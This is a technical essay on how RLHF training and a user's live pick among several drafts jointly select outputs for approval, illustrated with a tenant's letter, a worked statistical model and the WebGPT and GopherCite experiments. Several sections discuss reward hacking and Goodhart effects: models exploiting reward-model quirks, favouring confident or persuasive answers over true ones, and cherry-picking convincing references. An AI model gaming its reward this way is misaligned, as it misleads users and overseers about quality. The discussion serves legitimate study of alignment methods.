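# Human choice among AI options already optimized for approval

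## How the same preference comes to select twice

Many AI systems that produce text, code or pictures offer several outputs for one request and let the user pick. A tenant who wants a deposit back asks a chatbot for a letter to the landlord, gets four drafts and keeps the third. The company had already trained the chatbot on many earlier choices, in which other people read pairs of answers and marked the one they liked better. That training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. What people like in an answer therefore shaped the letter twice, first in training and again when the tenant chose.

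The *generator* is the model that writes the drafts, and the *option set* is the drafts shown together. *Trained selection* is selection that training has built into the generator. It is also called amortized selection, because the developer does it once and every later request benefits. *Live selection* happens among outputs that already exist, and either a person or a scoring model can do it.

Programmers encounter this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user guide, *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), describes a setting that runs two, three or four independent attempts at one task, after which the user keeps the best. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, said the feature would help users "quickly explore possible solutions and pick the best approach". This assumes that the attempts differ and that the user can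 tell which is best. In the forum post *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, one subscriber describes asking for four versions and then, instead of relying on their own judgment, pasting all four into a separate model to find out which one fits the request.

It isn't obvious how much the second selection adds. If training has already pushed every draft toward what people like, the tenant's four letters will be similar, and the tenant may well like the same faults that earlier readers liked. But the tenant also knows things that no training set contains, such as what the landlord is like.

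### Training a generator on picks

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) divide into three phases in *Direct Preference Optimization*. First, the developer fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. In the second phase, the language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, people mark the answer they prefer in each pair, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. In the third phase, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

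The amount of data can be modest. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Current quantities are mostly secret, as is the balance between comparisons made by humans and by other AI models. But people are still involved. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to help improve its models.

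To turn picks into numbers, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule. It gives every answer a hidden score r, the reward, and sets the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this rule. Because the data are comparisons, the scores are relative too. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. When both answers are wrong, the choice records only which one the reader minded less.

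For more than two options there is the Luce rule, a direct extension. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, use it to model people who pick one image out of four. With K options, the chance of picking option k is

P(k) = exp(r(k)) / [exp(r(1)) + … + exp(r(K))]

If one of the tenant's four drafts scores 1 point higher than the other three, which are tied, the tenant picks it 48% of the time. If all four score the same, each has a 25% chance of being picked, and the choice gives no information about reward. Real people don't follow either rule exactly. Lambert notes that measured preferences need not be consistent with one another, and that the number of options shown can change the result. The rules are still good enough for training and simple enough to calculate with.

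A reward model is reliable only for text that resembles the answers it learned from. A generator left free to chase the score would soon leave that territory, so the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity that training maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(trained generator ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical and is measured here in nats. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is also meant to preserve variety and keep the generator from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

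This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the ideal trained generator produces each answer with probability

trained probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, in other words, reweights what the starting model could already write. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however much people would have liked it. The setting β decides how hard the reward pulls. Take two drafts that the starting model writes equally often, with the first scoring 1 point higher. At β = 1 the trained generator writes the first draft 73% of the time, at β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A large β leaves the generator close to where it began. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the formula is a good guide to the direction of the change.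 Rafailov and colleagues also used it to construct a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which aims at the same ideal generator straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The 73% at β = 1 is the same figure that the Bradley–Terry rule gave for a person comparing the two drafts, and a result by Ferbach and colleagues explains why. They prove that if people pick by the Luce rule from a very large set of options generated by the starting model, the picked outputs follow the starting distribution multiplied by exp(r) and normalized. This is the RLHF solution at β = 1. A trained generator's outputs can therefore be thought of as already selected from many alternatives that the user never sees.

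Lambert describes current recipes for training generators that combine human approval, through RLHF, with rewards a program can check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. These checks select for correctness directly. No such check exists for a letter to a landlord, and most of what people ask a chatbot to write is more like the letter than the math problem.

### Picking among finished outputs

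The simplest form of live selection is *best-of-n*, which generates n outputs, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It is also called rejection sampling or reranking. The generator itself does not change, and all the extra work happens when it is used. Lambert says that providers often use related techniques in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products. The scorer can be a reward model, perhaps the one used to train the generator, or a person, such as the tenant, who chooses with n = 4.

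Best-of-n and RLHF have much the same effect on a model's outputs. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) studies a softened version of best-of-n, in which higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be chosen but not certain to be, as a way to sample approximately from the reweighted distribution above without changing the starting model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that can only sample outputs and score them, plain best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons its output wins. The same does not hold for average reward, where best-of-n falls short of the optimum.

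In an undated post from the GPT-3 era, OpenAI measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, the same quantity that appears in the training penalty. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. Keeping the best of four moves the output distribution by about 0.64 nats. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically moved it by around 10 nats before the results began to get worse, and best-of-n would have needed some 60,000 samples to move it as far. A person who picks less consistently than a scoring model moves the distribution by less than 0.64 nats. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the user's choice, since OpenAI also found that best-of-n improves results more per nat than reinforcement learning does when the total is small. Even so, in a product of this kind, most of the selection happens before the user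 sees anything.

### Approval and quality

Both selections respond to *approval*, meaning whatever makes a person pick, accept or upvote an output. *Quality* is what the person wants from the output, whether or not they can see it when they choose. The tenant may approve of a letter because it sounds firm and cites a statute, but its quality depends on whether it gets the deposit back.

Citations can win votes even when they don't support an answer's claims. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public site where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots with web search, and voted for the better one. The site collected over 12,000 votes. For about 800 conversations, the team had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to. They then added citation counts to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting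 citations were associated with more votes (coefficient 0.285), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). Visitors who don't open the cited pages can't tell the two kinds apart.

The finding is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues note, and it does not hold everywhere. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers favored fewer citations overall and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. People reading about research may be more inclined to check citations. If so, the gap between approval and quality depends on the reader and the task as well as on the generator.

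These vote counts don't measure whether readers ended up better informed. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) comes closer by testing how accurately people judged whether claims were true with the help of AI advice written in different rhetorical styles. The style people liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the one that helped most ranked only in the middle of their preferences.

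Goodhart's law is the maxim from economics that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure when people optimize hard for it. In RLHF, according to Lambert, performance on the real goal typically improves along with the score for a while, then declines as the score keeps rising. The score can be a poor guide because the reward model misjudges what people approve of, or because people approve of something that isn't good. OpenAI's post addresses the first problem and explicitly sets aside the second.

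The difference matters when a person makes the live selection. Lambert mentions generators that learned to repeat rare words because the reward model, through a quirk, scored them highly. A tenant who finds such a draft among the four will reject it at a glance. Lambert's other example is the long, confident answer that scores well without being any more helpful. The reward model correctly predicted that people like such answers, and the tenant probably will too. This is a *shared error*, a gap between approval and quality that affects selection both in training and in live use.

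The value of the tenant's pick then depends on three questions, and the answers vary a good deal between products.

The effect of a person's choice depends on how much the options differ. Choosing among four drafts with the same reward amounts to picking at random, and training toward one reward tends to make drafts alike.

Miroyan and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows the intent behind it, so that person's choice can add information that any reward model lacks. They had three experts judge 100 of the site's comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the voter's private knowledge of what they wanted and some from noise, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much comes from each.

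A tenant who is misled by a draft's confident tone, as earlier readers were, selects for that tone a second time. If the tenant looks up the statute instead, they apply a test that the earlier readers may never have used, and can reject a draft that all of those readers would have kept.

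## A worked model of two selections in a row

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a trained generator leaves for the tenant's pick to do. Suppose that every draft letter has a quality Q, and that its approval A is this quality plus an error E:

A = Q + E

Quality Q and error E are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error stands for anything that makes people like a letter more or less than it deserves, such as a confident tone. The correlation between approval and quality is then 1/√2, or 0.71, and someone who compares two drafts prefers the better one 75% of the time.

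In this model, training keeps only the top 10% of drafts by approval. The tenant sees four of these and picks the one with the highest approval. Real RLHF reweights drafts more smoothly, but Ved Sriraman and Adam Block prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that keeping the top 1/M of outputs by score (here, M is 10) exactly solves a problem much like the RLHF one, with a penalty that applies only when an output becomes more than M times as likely as before. The cutoff is also fairly mild, moving the distribution of drafts by log 10, or 2.3 nats, compared with about 10 nats in OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

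### When the judge shares the training error

Approval has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the average of the top 10% of a normal distribution lies 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Average approval after training is therefore 2.48. Quality and error contribute equally to approval, so training raises the average of each by 1.24, which means the letters are much better than before but people also overrate them more.

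The surviving drafts sit in a narrow band of approval, whose variance falls from 2 to 0.338. To see what this does to quality, split quality into two parts:

Q = A/2 + D, where D = (Q − E)/2

D is independent of approval, so a cutoff on approval leaves its variance at 0.5. After training, the variance of quality is 0.338/4 + 0.5 = 0.585, down from 1, and the variance of error is the same. Their covariance, which started at zero, is now 0.338/4 − 0.5 = −0.415. Dividing by 0.585 gives a correlation of −0.71 between quality and error. The more appealing a letter is for reasons other than quality, the less quality it needs to survive the cutoff, so among the survivors such appeal is a sign of lower quality.

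After training, approval is a weaker guide to quality. Its covariance with quality is half the variance of approval, or 0.169. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations of approval (0.582) and quality (0.765) gives a correlation of 0.38, down from 0.71 before training.

The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the tenant picked from four untrained drafts, the pick would raise approval by 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 and quality by half that, 0.73. Among trained drafts, the best of four exceeds the average by only 0.64 in approval and so by 0.32 in quality, which is less than half the quality gain from untrained drafts.

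Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. The standard example is a university entrance test, which predicts grades only weakly among admitted students because the applicants with low scores are missing from the comparison. The test is as good as it was, but the scores vary less within this group. Similarly, the tenant reads as well as before, but the developer has already removed most of the drafts that the tenant would easily have recognized as bad.

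### When the judge makes different errors

Now suppose that the tenant judges by Q + E′, where the new error E′ is just as large as the old one but independent of it. Perhaps the tenant ignores tone and looks up the statute, but misreads it as often as earlier readers fell for the tone. With untrained drafts this tenant would gain 0.73, exactly like the other one. With trained drafts the gain is

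1.03 × 0.585/√(0.585 + 1) = 0.48

That is one and a half times the 0.32 that the same-error judge gets, although the two judges are equally accurate on ordinary drafts. Training still reduces what the independent judge gets, because the surviving letters vary less in quality. Even a perfect judge, who sees Q directly, would gain only 0.79 from picking among four trained drafts, compared with 1.03 among untrained ones.

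The two judges also have opposite effects on the error that training built in. The judge who shares that error raises its average from 1.24 to 1.56. The independent judge lowers it to about 0.9, because among trained drafts, the better ones tend to have less of it. The independent judge also introduces a new error, but it rises from zero to about 0.8 because training had not already built it in.

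Most real judges fall between these two. If the tenant's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the training error, the gain is a little under 0.4. The next table adds a much stricter cutoff of one draft in 22,000 (10 nats).

| | No training | Top 10% kept | Top 1 in 22,000 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality before the pick | 0 | 1.24 | 2.93 |
| Correlation of approval with quality | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
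| Gain from best of four, same error as training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Gain from best of four, independent error | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

As training gets stricter, the gain for the judge who shares training's error shrinks toward zero. The independent judge's gain levels off at about 0.42, because half of the original variation in quality lies in D, which selection on approval does not change. The independence of the judge's errors therefore matters more the stricter the training has been.

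### Training that leaves the spread alone

These results depend on the cutoff. The ideal RLHF solution multiplies the starting probability of each draft by exp(r/β), and with normal distributions this has a quite different effect. Taking approval as the reward, the multiplier is exp(Q/β) × exp(E/β), so it acts on quality and error separately. For quality, it turns the starting density exp(−q²/2) into

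exp(−q²/2) × exp(q/β) ∝ exp(−(q − 1/β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve moved to the right by 1/β. The error moves by the same amount, and quality and error remain independent. With β = 0.81, average quality rises by 1.24, as it did under the cutoff, but the standard deviations are still 1 and the correlation between approval and quality is still 0.71. The tenant's pick is worth the full 0.73. This form of training also moves the distribution less for the same gain in average quality, by 1.5 nats compared with 2.3 under the cutoff.

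Training toward approval therefore weakens the live pick only if something stops the reward distribution from shifting upward with its shape unchanged. A ceiling on reward can do this. If the starting drafts have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.29. Training with β = 0.1 raises the average to 0.90, close to the ceiling, and reduces the standard deviation to 0.10. This can also happen when the starting model has only a handful of ways to write the letter. A small β then puts nearly all the probability on one of them, and the tenant sees four near-copies. A cutoff on the drafts that training reinforces, as in the worked model, has a similar effect.

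All of these seem more realistic than a normal distribution with no upper end. People can only like a letter to the landlord so much, and a developer can only train on drafts the generator produces. Studies of trained generators also suggest this. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning for image models, cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made a model's pictures less diverse. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes a related pattern in language models trained on checkable rewards. The trained model is more likely to succeed in one attempt, but the original model solves more problems when each problem gets many attempts. The amount of shrinkage in any given product still has to be measured. It also affects later training, since Ferbach and colleagues found that reward grows in proportion to its variance when a generator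 is retrained on users' picks.

### How the two selections add up

When both selections use the same score, they act as one stronger selection. A judge who chooses from a large option set by the Luce rule multiplies training's factor of exp(r/β) by exp(r), and training alone with a smaller β would have produced the same result. Results about stronger selection therefore also apply to the two selections combined. The effect of the additional selection from the live pick depends on where training has already left the generator.

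In the worked model, choosing from more drafts always raises average quality, but with quickly diminishing returns. With an untrained generator, picking the draft with the highest approval out of four raises average quality by 0.73, out of 100 by 1.77, and out of 10,000 by 2.72. Error grows by the same amounts, so the winning draft is increasingly overrated.

That reassuring result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose that one draft in a thousand contains a quirk that adds 10 to its score, such as the strings of rare words that some reward models score too highly, and that these drafts are otherwise ordinary. Keeping the top 10% by score still gives an average quality of 1.23, and keeping the top 1% raises it to 1.72. Keeping only the top 0.1% lowers it to 0.02, because almost every remaining draft was selected only for its quirk.

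A second selection can lower or raise average quality, depending on who makes it. After training that keeps the top 1%, one draft in ten has the quirk, so a set of four contains at least one such draft 34% of the time. If the same reward model picks from the four, it chooses a quirky draft whenever there is one, and average quality falls from 1.72 to about 1.4. If a tenant who shares the model's ordinary errors but always rejects gibberish picks instead, average quality rises to about 2.1.

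In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both outcomes. They also write the reward as quality plus error, and they distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extremes are at least as rare as those of an exponential distribution, from heavy-tailed ones. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty in RLHF raises average quality without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with quality, keeping only outputs above a higher and higher score eventually returns average quality to where it began, because an extremely high score is then nearly always due to a very large error. The quirk in the example above adds a fixed 10 points, whereas a heavy-tailed error has no maximum size, though larger errors are rarer.

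The KL penalty doesn't help in the heavy-tailed case. A generator can produce outputs that score above some very high value t with probability c/t, which adds about c to its average reward. As t grows, the KL divergence this adds shrinks to zero. The generator's average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero and its average quality is no better.

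Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The models' scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model and 30,000 strings of random tokens looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on the random strings. The team also searched directly for text with an extreme score. A generator that used the best text they found 1% of the time would move by 13 nats and gain only 0.03 in reward. These results are moderately good news, but they cover only two fairly small models, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The proof that quality keeps rising also assumes that error is independent of quality, and the team thinks real reward models violate this assumption.

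### A score that fails at the top

Approval that comes from a rating scale can't have heavy tails, because the scale ends. It can still be misleading near its upper end. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze this case for best-of-n. They replace each output's score with its percentile u among the generator's outputs, from 0 to 1. The percentile of the best of n outputs then has density n × u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. If q(u) is the average quality of outputs at percentile u, best-of-n gives an average quality of

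f(n) = ∫ q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

In this example, quality is q(u) = u − u⁹/2, which rises with the score up to about the 83rd percentile and then falls. Average quality is 0.45 for a single output and 0.65 for the best of four, and it peaks at 0.66 for the best of six. It then falls to 0.55 for the best of 64 and approaches 0.5 as the number of outputs grows. Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. They compare the decline beyond it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

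Their main theorem states that f either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This leaves four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. If u¹⁰⁰⁰ is added to the example, so that the top tenth of a percent of outputs are excellent, average quality climbs to 0.66 at n = 7, drops to 0.60 near n = 50, and then climbs past 1. However, f(n) never has more turning points than q(u). If quality rises and then falls as the score increases, the usual picture of Goodhart's law, average quality can change direction at most once as n grows. For large n, whether average quality rises or falls depends on whether quality is rising or falling with the score at the very top.

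Khalaf and colleagues had small reward models pick from up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using a stronger reward model's scores to stand in for true quality. Some of the small models produced the rise and fall. Others disagreed with the stronger model so consistently that the best policy was not to select at all. Because the experiment compared reward models only with another reward model, it concerns errors in predicting approval and does not show how far approval departs from quality.

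One remedy they test is a softened version of best-of-n, which picks each output with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). With λ = 1, this is the Luce rule. A tenant who chooses a little inconsistently therefore already has some protection against a score that is unreliable for the highest-scoring outputs. Where the score is reliable, the same inconsistency loses some of the gain.

### Whether best-of-n is a good method

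A related dispute concerns how well best-of-n performs when the developer chooses n carefully. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare its average true reward with that of some better generator. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n falls short by at most

C/N + √N × ε

where N is the number of outputs, C measures how rarely the generator produces answers like the better one's, and ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on the generator's outputs. A larger N makes it likelier that a good answer is in the set. It also reaches further into unusual outputs, where the reward model is least reliable. The best compromise leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-n can't do better, while a more cautious selection rule gets down to order ε. With ε = 0.001, the difference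 is between roughly 0.01 and 0.001. They also observed the decline in practice. On a set of school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose at first and then fell as N grew, even as the reward model's scores kept going up.

The 2026 reply by Sriraman and Block (Block also worked on the earlier paper) measures success by win rate instead. By that measure, a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. The worst case for average reward depends on a few rare outputs that the reward model badly misjudges. Win rate counts each such mistake as one lost comparison, whereas average reward counts its full size. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure when people's comparisons are the only evidence of quality. That seems reasonable for style, but it is less convincing for the tenant, for whom a letter that admits to damaging the apartment is a much worse loss than a slightly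 weaker letter.

According to both papers, too large an N does harm. In the win-rate analysis, the harm is proportional to N times the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block pick at random from the top 1/M of the outputs, with M fixed, so that generating more outputs can't make the selection more extreme.

The reward model's error rate depends on the generator, so training changes it. In the worked model, ranking by approval puts 25% of pairs of untrained drafts in the wrong order, but nearly 40% of pairs of trained ones. A value of N that suited the original generator may therefore be too high after training. Four drafts is a small number by these standards, so most of the danger of selecting too hard comes from training. But a live pick that uses the same score continues from where training stopped, and if training has already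 passed the peak, even a choice among four makes the result slightly worse on average. OpenAI tried this combination with its question-answering model WebGPT, using one reward model for both steps.

### Filtering compared with training

So far the model has treated training and picking as the same kind of operation at different strengths. Alignment researchers have argued over whether this is right. The December 2022 forum post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* said that RLHF seemed no worse than other ways of getting useful work out of a model, such as generating 100 outputs and having a different model choose the best. It acknowledged that many of the forum's readers disagreed.

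The case for filtering starts from the fact that people giving feedback often approve of a convincing fabrication more than an honest "I don't know." In ordinary human writing, however, text that sounds well reasoned tends to be right, and a model that has learned to imitate human writing reproduces some of that correlation. Filtering chooses among texts in which the correlation still holds, whereas training changes how the model produces text and may make its answers more persuasive in ways unrelated to whether they are true.

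Suppose persuasiveness and truth have a correlation of 0.5 across a model's answers. Filtering for the most persuasive of 1,000 answers yields one that is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations more persuasive than the model's average answer and, because of the correlation, 1.62 standard deviations truer. Training could satisfy the judge equally by making every answer 3.24 standard deviations more persuasive without making any of them truer.

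Training for persuasiveness might remove the correlation between persuasiveness and truth that filtering relied on. Suppose a model contains one mechanism that makes text both true and persuasive, and another that makes it persuasive whether or not it is true. Training gives control of the answer to whichever mechanism produces more persuasive text. If that is the second, persuasive answers are no longer more likely to be true.

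The main objection is that in the exact RLHF solution, the reweighting depends only on reward. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative probability, so among answers of any given persuasiveness, the proportion that are true stays the same as before training. In the worked model, drafts with approval A have an average quality of A/2 before training, after a cutoff, and after exponential reweighting. Ideal RLHF therefore preserves the original connection between approval and quality exactly as well as filtering does, and it can't simply add persuasiveness to every answer.

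The objection is correct about the ideal, but the argument could survive in two ways. First, actual training only approximates the ideal. Gradient descent adjusts mechanisms inside a network, the network receives rewards for a limited number of answers, and it may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. It is unclear how far training departs from the ideal in practice. Second, filtering may owe part of its good reputation to the fact that nobody filters very hard. A filter as strong as OpenAI's training would also find plenty of answers that are persuasive and wrong.

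The other difference, which exists even in the ideal case, is how each method responds to a very large score. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one nonsensical sentence that a faulty reward model scores at 100,000. Choosing at random from the sentences that score above 99 produces the nonsense about once in 10,000 tries. Under exponential reweighting, the nonsense makes up half of all output once β falls to about 7,200. At that setting, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has taught the model almost nothing useful by then. Exponential reweighting, unlike a rule based on rank, takes into account how far ahead the top score is. Capping the reward removes most of this difference.

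The tenant can't choose between the two methods, because the filter comes after the training. In picking a draft, the tenant can directly use only whatever connection between persuasiveness and truth remains among the four drafts on the screen, not the connection that existed in the starting model.

If training came close to the ideal, approval is as informative about truth as it was before, and the loss is the restriction of range from the worked model. If training made every answer more persuasive by the same amount, all four drafts sound better than they are, but the differences between them are as informative as before. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the most persuasive of the four still raises truth by 0.51. If training left the answers under the control of a mechanism unrelated to truth, the drafts differ only in persuasiveness, and picking by approval does not raise truth at all.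 A tenant who checks the statute can still reject all four drafts, but can't find a better one among them.

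## WebGPT and GopherCite: selecting again with the same reward model

If the reward model used to train a generator is also used to select among its answers after training, the selection should add less wherever training has made the answers' rewards more similar. OpenAI in 2021 and DeepMind in 2022 tested this with systems that look up answers to questions and cite their evidence. Each lab trained a generator against a reward model, used the same reward model to select among the trained generator's answers, and paid people to judge the selected answers. People took no part in the selection.

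### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched Bing, opened links and saved quotations, then wrote a paragraph-length answer with the quotations as references.

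The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons, in which contractors read two answers and said which was more useful overall. Each comparison took about ten minutes. The contractors judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge backed each claim, but did not have to do their own research. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement.

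OpenAI used these data in four ways:

- Behavior cloning trained the model to imitate the demonstrations.
- Reward modeling trained a second model on about 16,000 of the comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer.
- Reinforcement learning trained the imitation-trained model further against the reward model, with the usual KL penalty.
- Best-of-n used the same reward model to pick from 4, 16 or 64 answers.

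With the largest model, raters preferred the best of 64 imitation-trained answers to a single one 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learned model to a single imitation-trained answer 58% of the time. When both models used best-of-n, reinforcement learning gave little advantage, and OpenAI left it out of the WebGPT systems it evaluated in full.

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 68% preference corresponds to a reward lead of 0.75, and a 58% preference to a lead of 0.32. If the two gains had added up, as they do in the worked model when training doesn't change the spread, raters would have preferred the combination to the original model about 75% of the time. The actual rate was close to the 68% that best-of-64 achieved alone.

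This is a poor result for reinforcement learning, but it is less discouraging for the tenant, who receives a generator already trained by a company and wants to know what picking adds to it. In WebGPT, picking raised the reinforcement-learned model's lead from 0.32 to roughly 0.75. By the same arithmetic, raters would prefer its reranked answers to its single answers about 60% of the time. The second selection lost perhaps 40% of its value.

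Nakano and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the overlap. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n optimize against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning. If the trained answers already exploit the reward model's mistakes, best-of-n favors the answers that exploit them most. Reinforcement learning also lowers the generator's entropy, so its searches and answers vary less and 64 attempts cover fewer possibilities.

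The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A person who reads the answers before choosing can ignore the reward model's mistakes, but low entropy limits every chooser, because nobody can pick an answer that the generator didn't write.

The amount of drift fits either explanation. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the largest model at about 12 nats from the imitation-trained model, while the formula for best-of-n gives 3.2 nats for n = 64. Reinforcement learning produced almost four times as much drift as best-of-64 and less than half the gain in reward.

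But best-of-n also had advantages unrelated to selecting twice. It used far more computation per question. The web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts could visit many more sites before the reward model scored what they had found. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation-trained and reranked models, so it may have been more reliable on those than on answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also avoids the careful tuning that reinforcement learning needs.

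Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning just by tuning the imitation-trained baseline. They adjusted how long it trained on the demonstrations and how randomly it sampled its answers.

At five minutes per answer, a person would need over five hours to read the 64 answers that WebGPT's reward model chooses from, so they will choose from a much smaller set. The contractors' disagreements suggest that the choice will also be noisy. But the person who asked the question has an advantage over the reward model because they know what they wanted to find out. Human choice could therefore produce a result above or below the 60% figure.

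The evaluation also could not reveal when raters approved of something wrong, because the raters who compared the WebGPT models with one another used the same criteria that had produced the training comparisons. It could reveal only where the reward model mispredicted their approval. Nakano and colleagues warn that this procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references don't fairly represent the evidence.

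### GopherCite

DeepMind's version of the test produced more mixed results. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built GopherCite from a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search, reads the top results, and writes an answer backed by one word-for-word quotation.

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. They also said which of two answers they preferred. A reward model trained on about 33,000 such pairs then served for both reinforcement learning and reranking. The final test used 115 short factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5. This table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

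| | NaturalQuestions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement-learned model, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, reranked | 80.0% (best of 64) | 57.9% (best of 64) |
| Reinforcement-learned model, reranked | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Without reranking, reinforcement learning raised scores by about 10 points on both sets. With reranking, the supervised model scored 5 points higher on NaturalQuestions, which resembles the WebGPT result. That lead is only six questions out of 115, though, and the 90% confidence intervals extend 6 or 7 points on either side of each score. Reranking added 30 points for the supervised model and 14 for the reinforcement learning model, a difference larger than the 5-point lead.

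On ELI5, reranking added about 21 points to each model, so it was almost as effective on the model already trained against the same reward model. The reinforcement-learned model stayed ahead at every number of candidates, although Menick and colleagues conclude overall that supervised training beats reinforcement learning once reranking is used. The 66.9% is somewhat inflated because the team reported the best of 16 after seeing that 16 worked best. When raters instead compared each model's best of 64 with top-voted Reddit answers, they preferred the two models' answers at almost the same rate, 42.9% of the time for the reinforcement-learned model and 41.7% for the supervised one.

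The team suggests two reasons for the reversal on NaturalQuestions. Reinforcement learning may have made the sampled answers less diverse, so that there was less to gain from sampling many candidates. The training also used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions, which may have tuned the generator to give long explanations at the expense of short facts. The second reason would explain the difference between the two sets without double selection. There was also little room for improvement, since the human annotators' reference answers for NaturalQuestions scored only 83.5%.

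The ELI5 results also suggest that selection can go too far. As the number of candidates grew, raters found fewer of the reinforcement-learned model's winning answers plausible. The reward model may have been favoring a close match between claim and quotation at the expense of relevance. GopherCite gave an answer of this kind when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It replied that strawberries are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a web page saying so. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, and a person choosing among four answers would skip it immediately.

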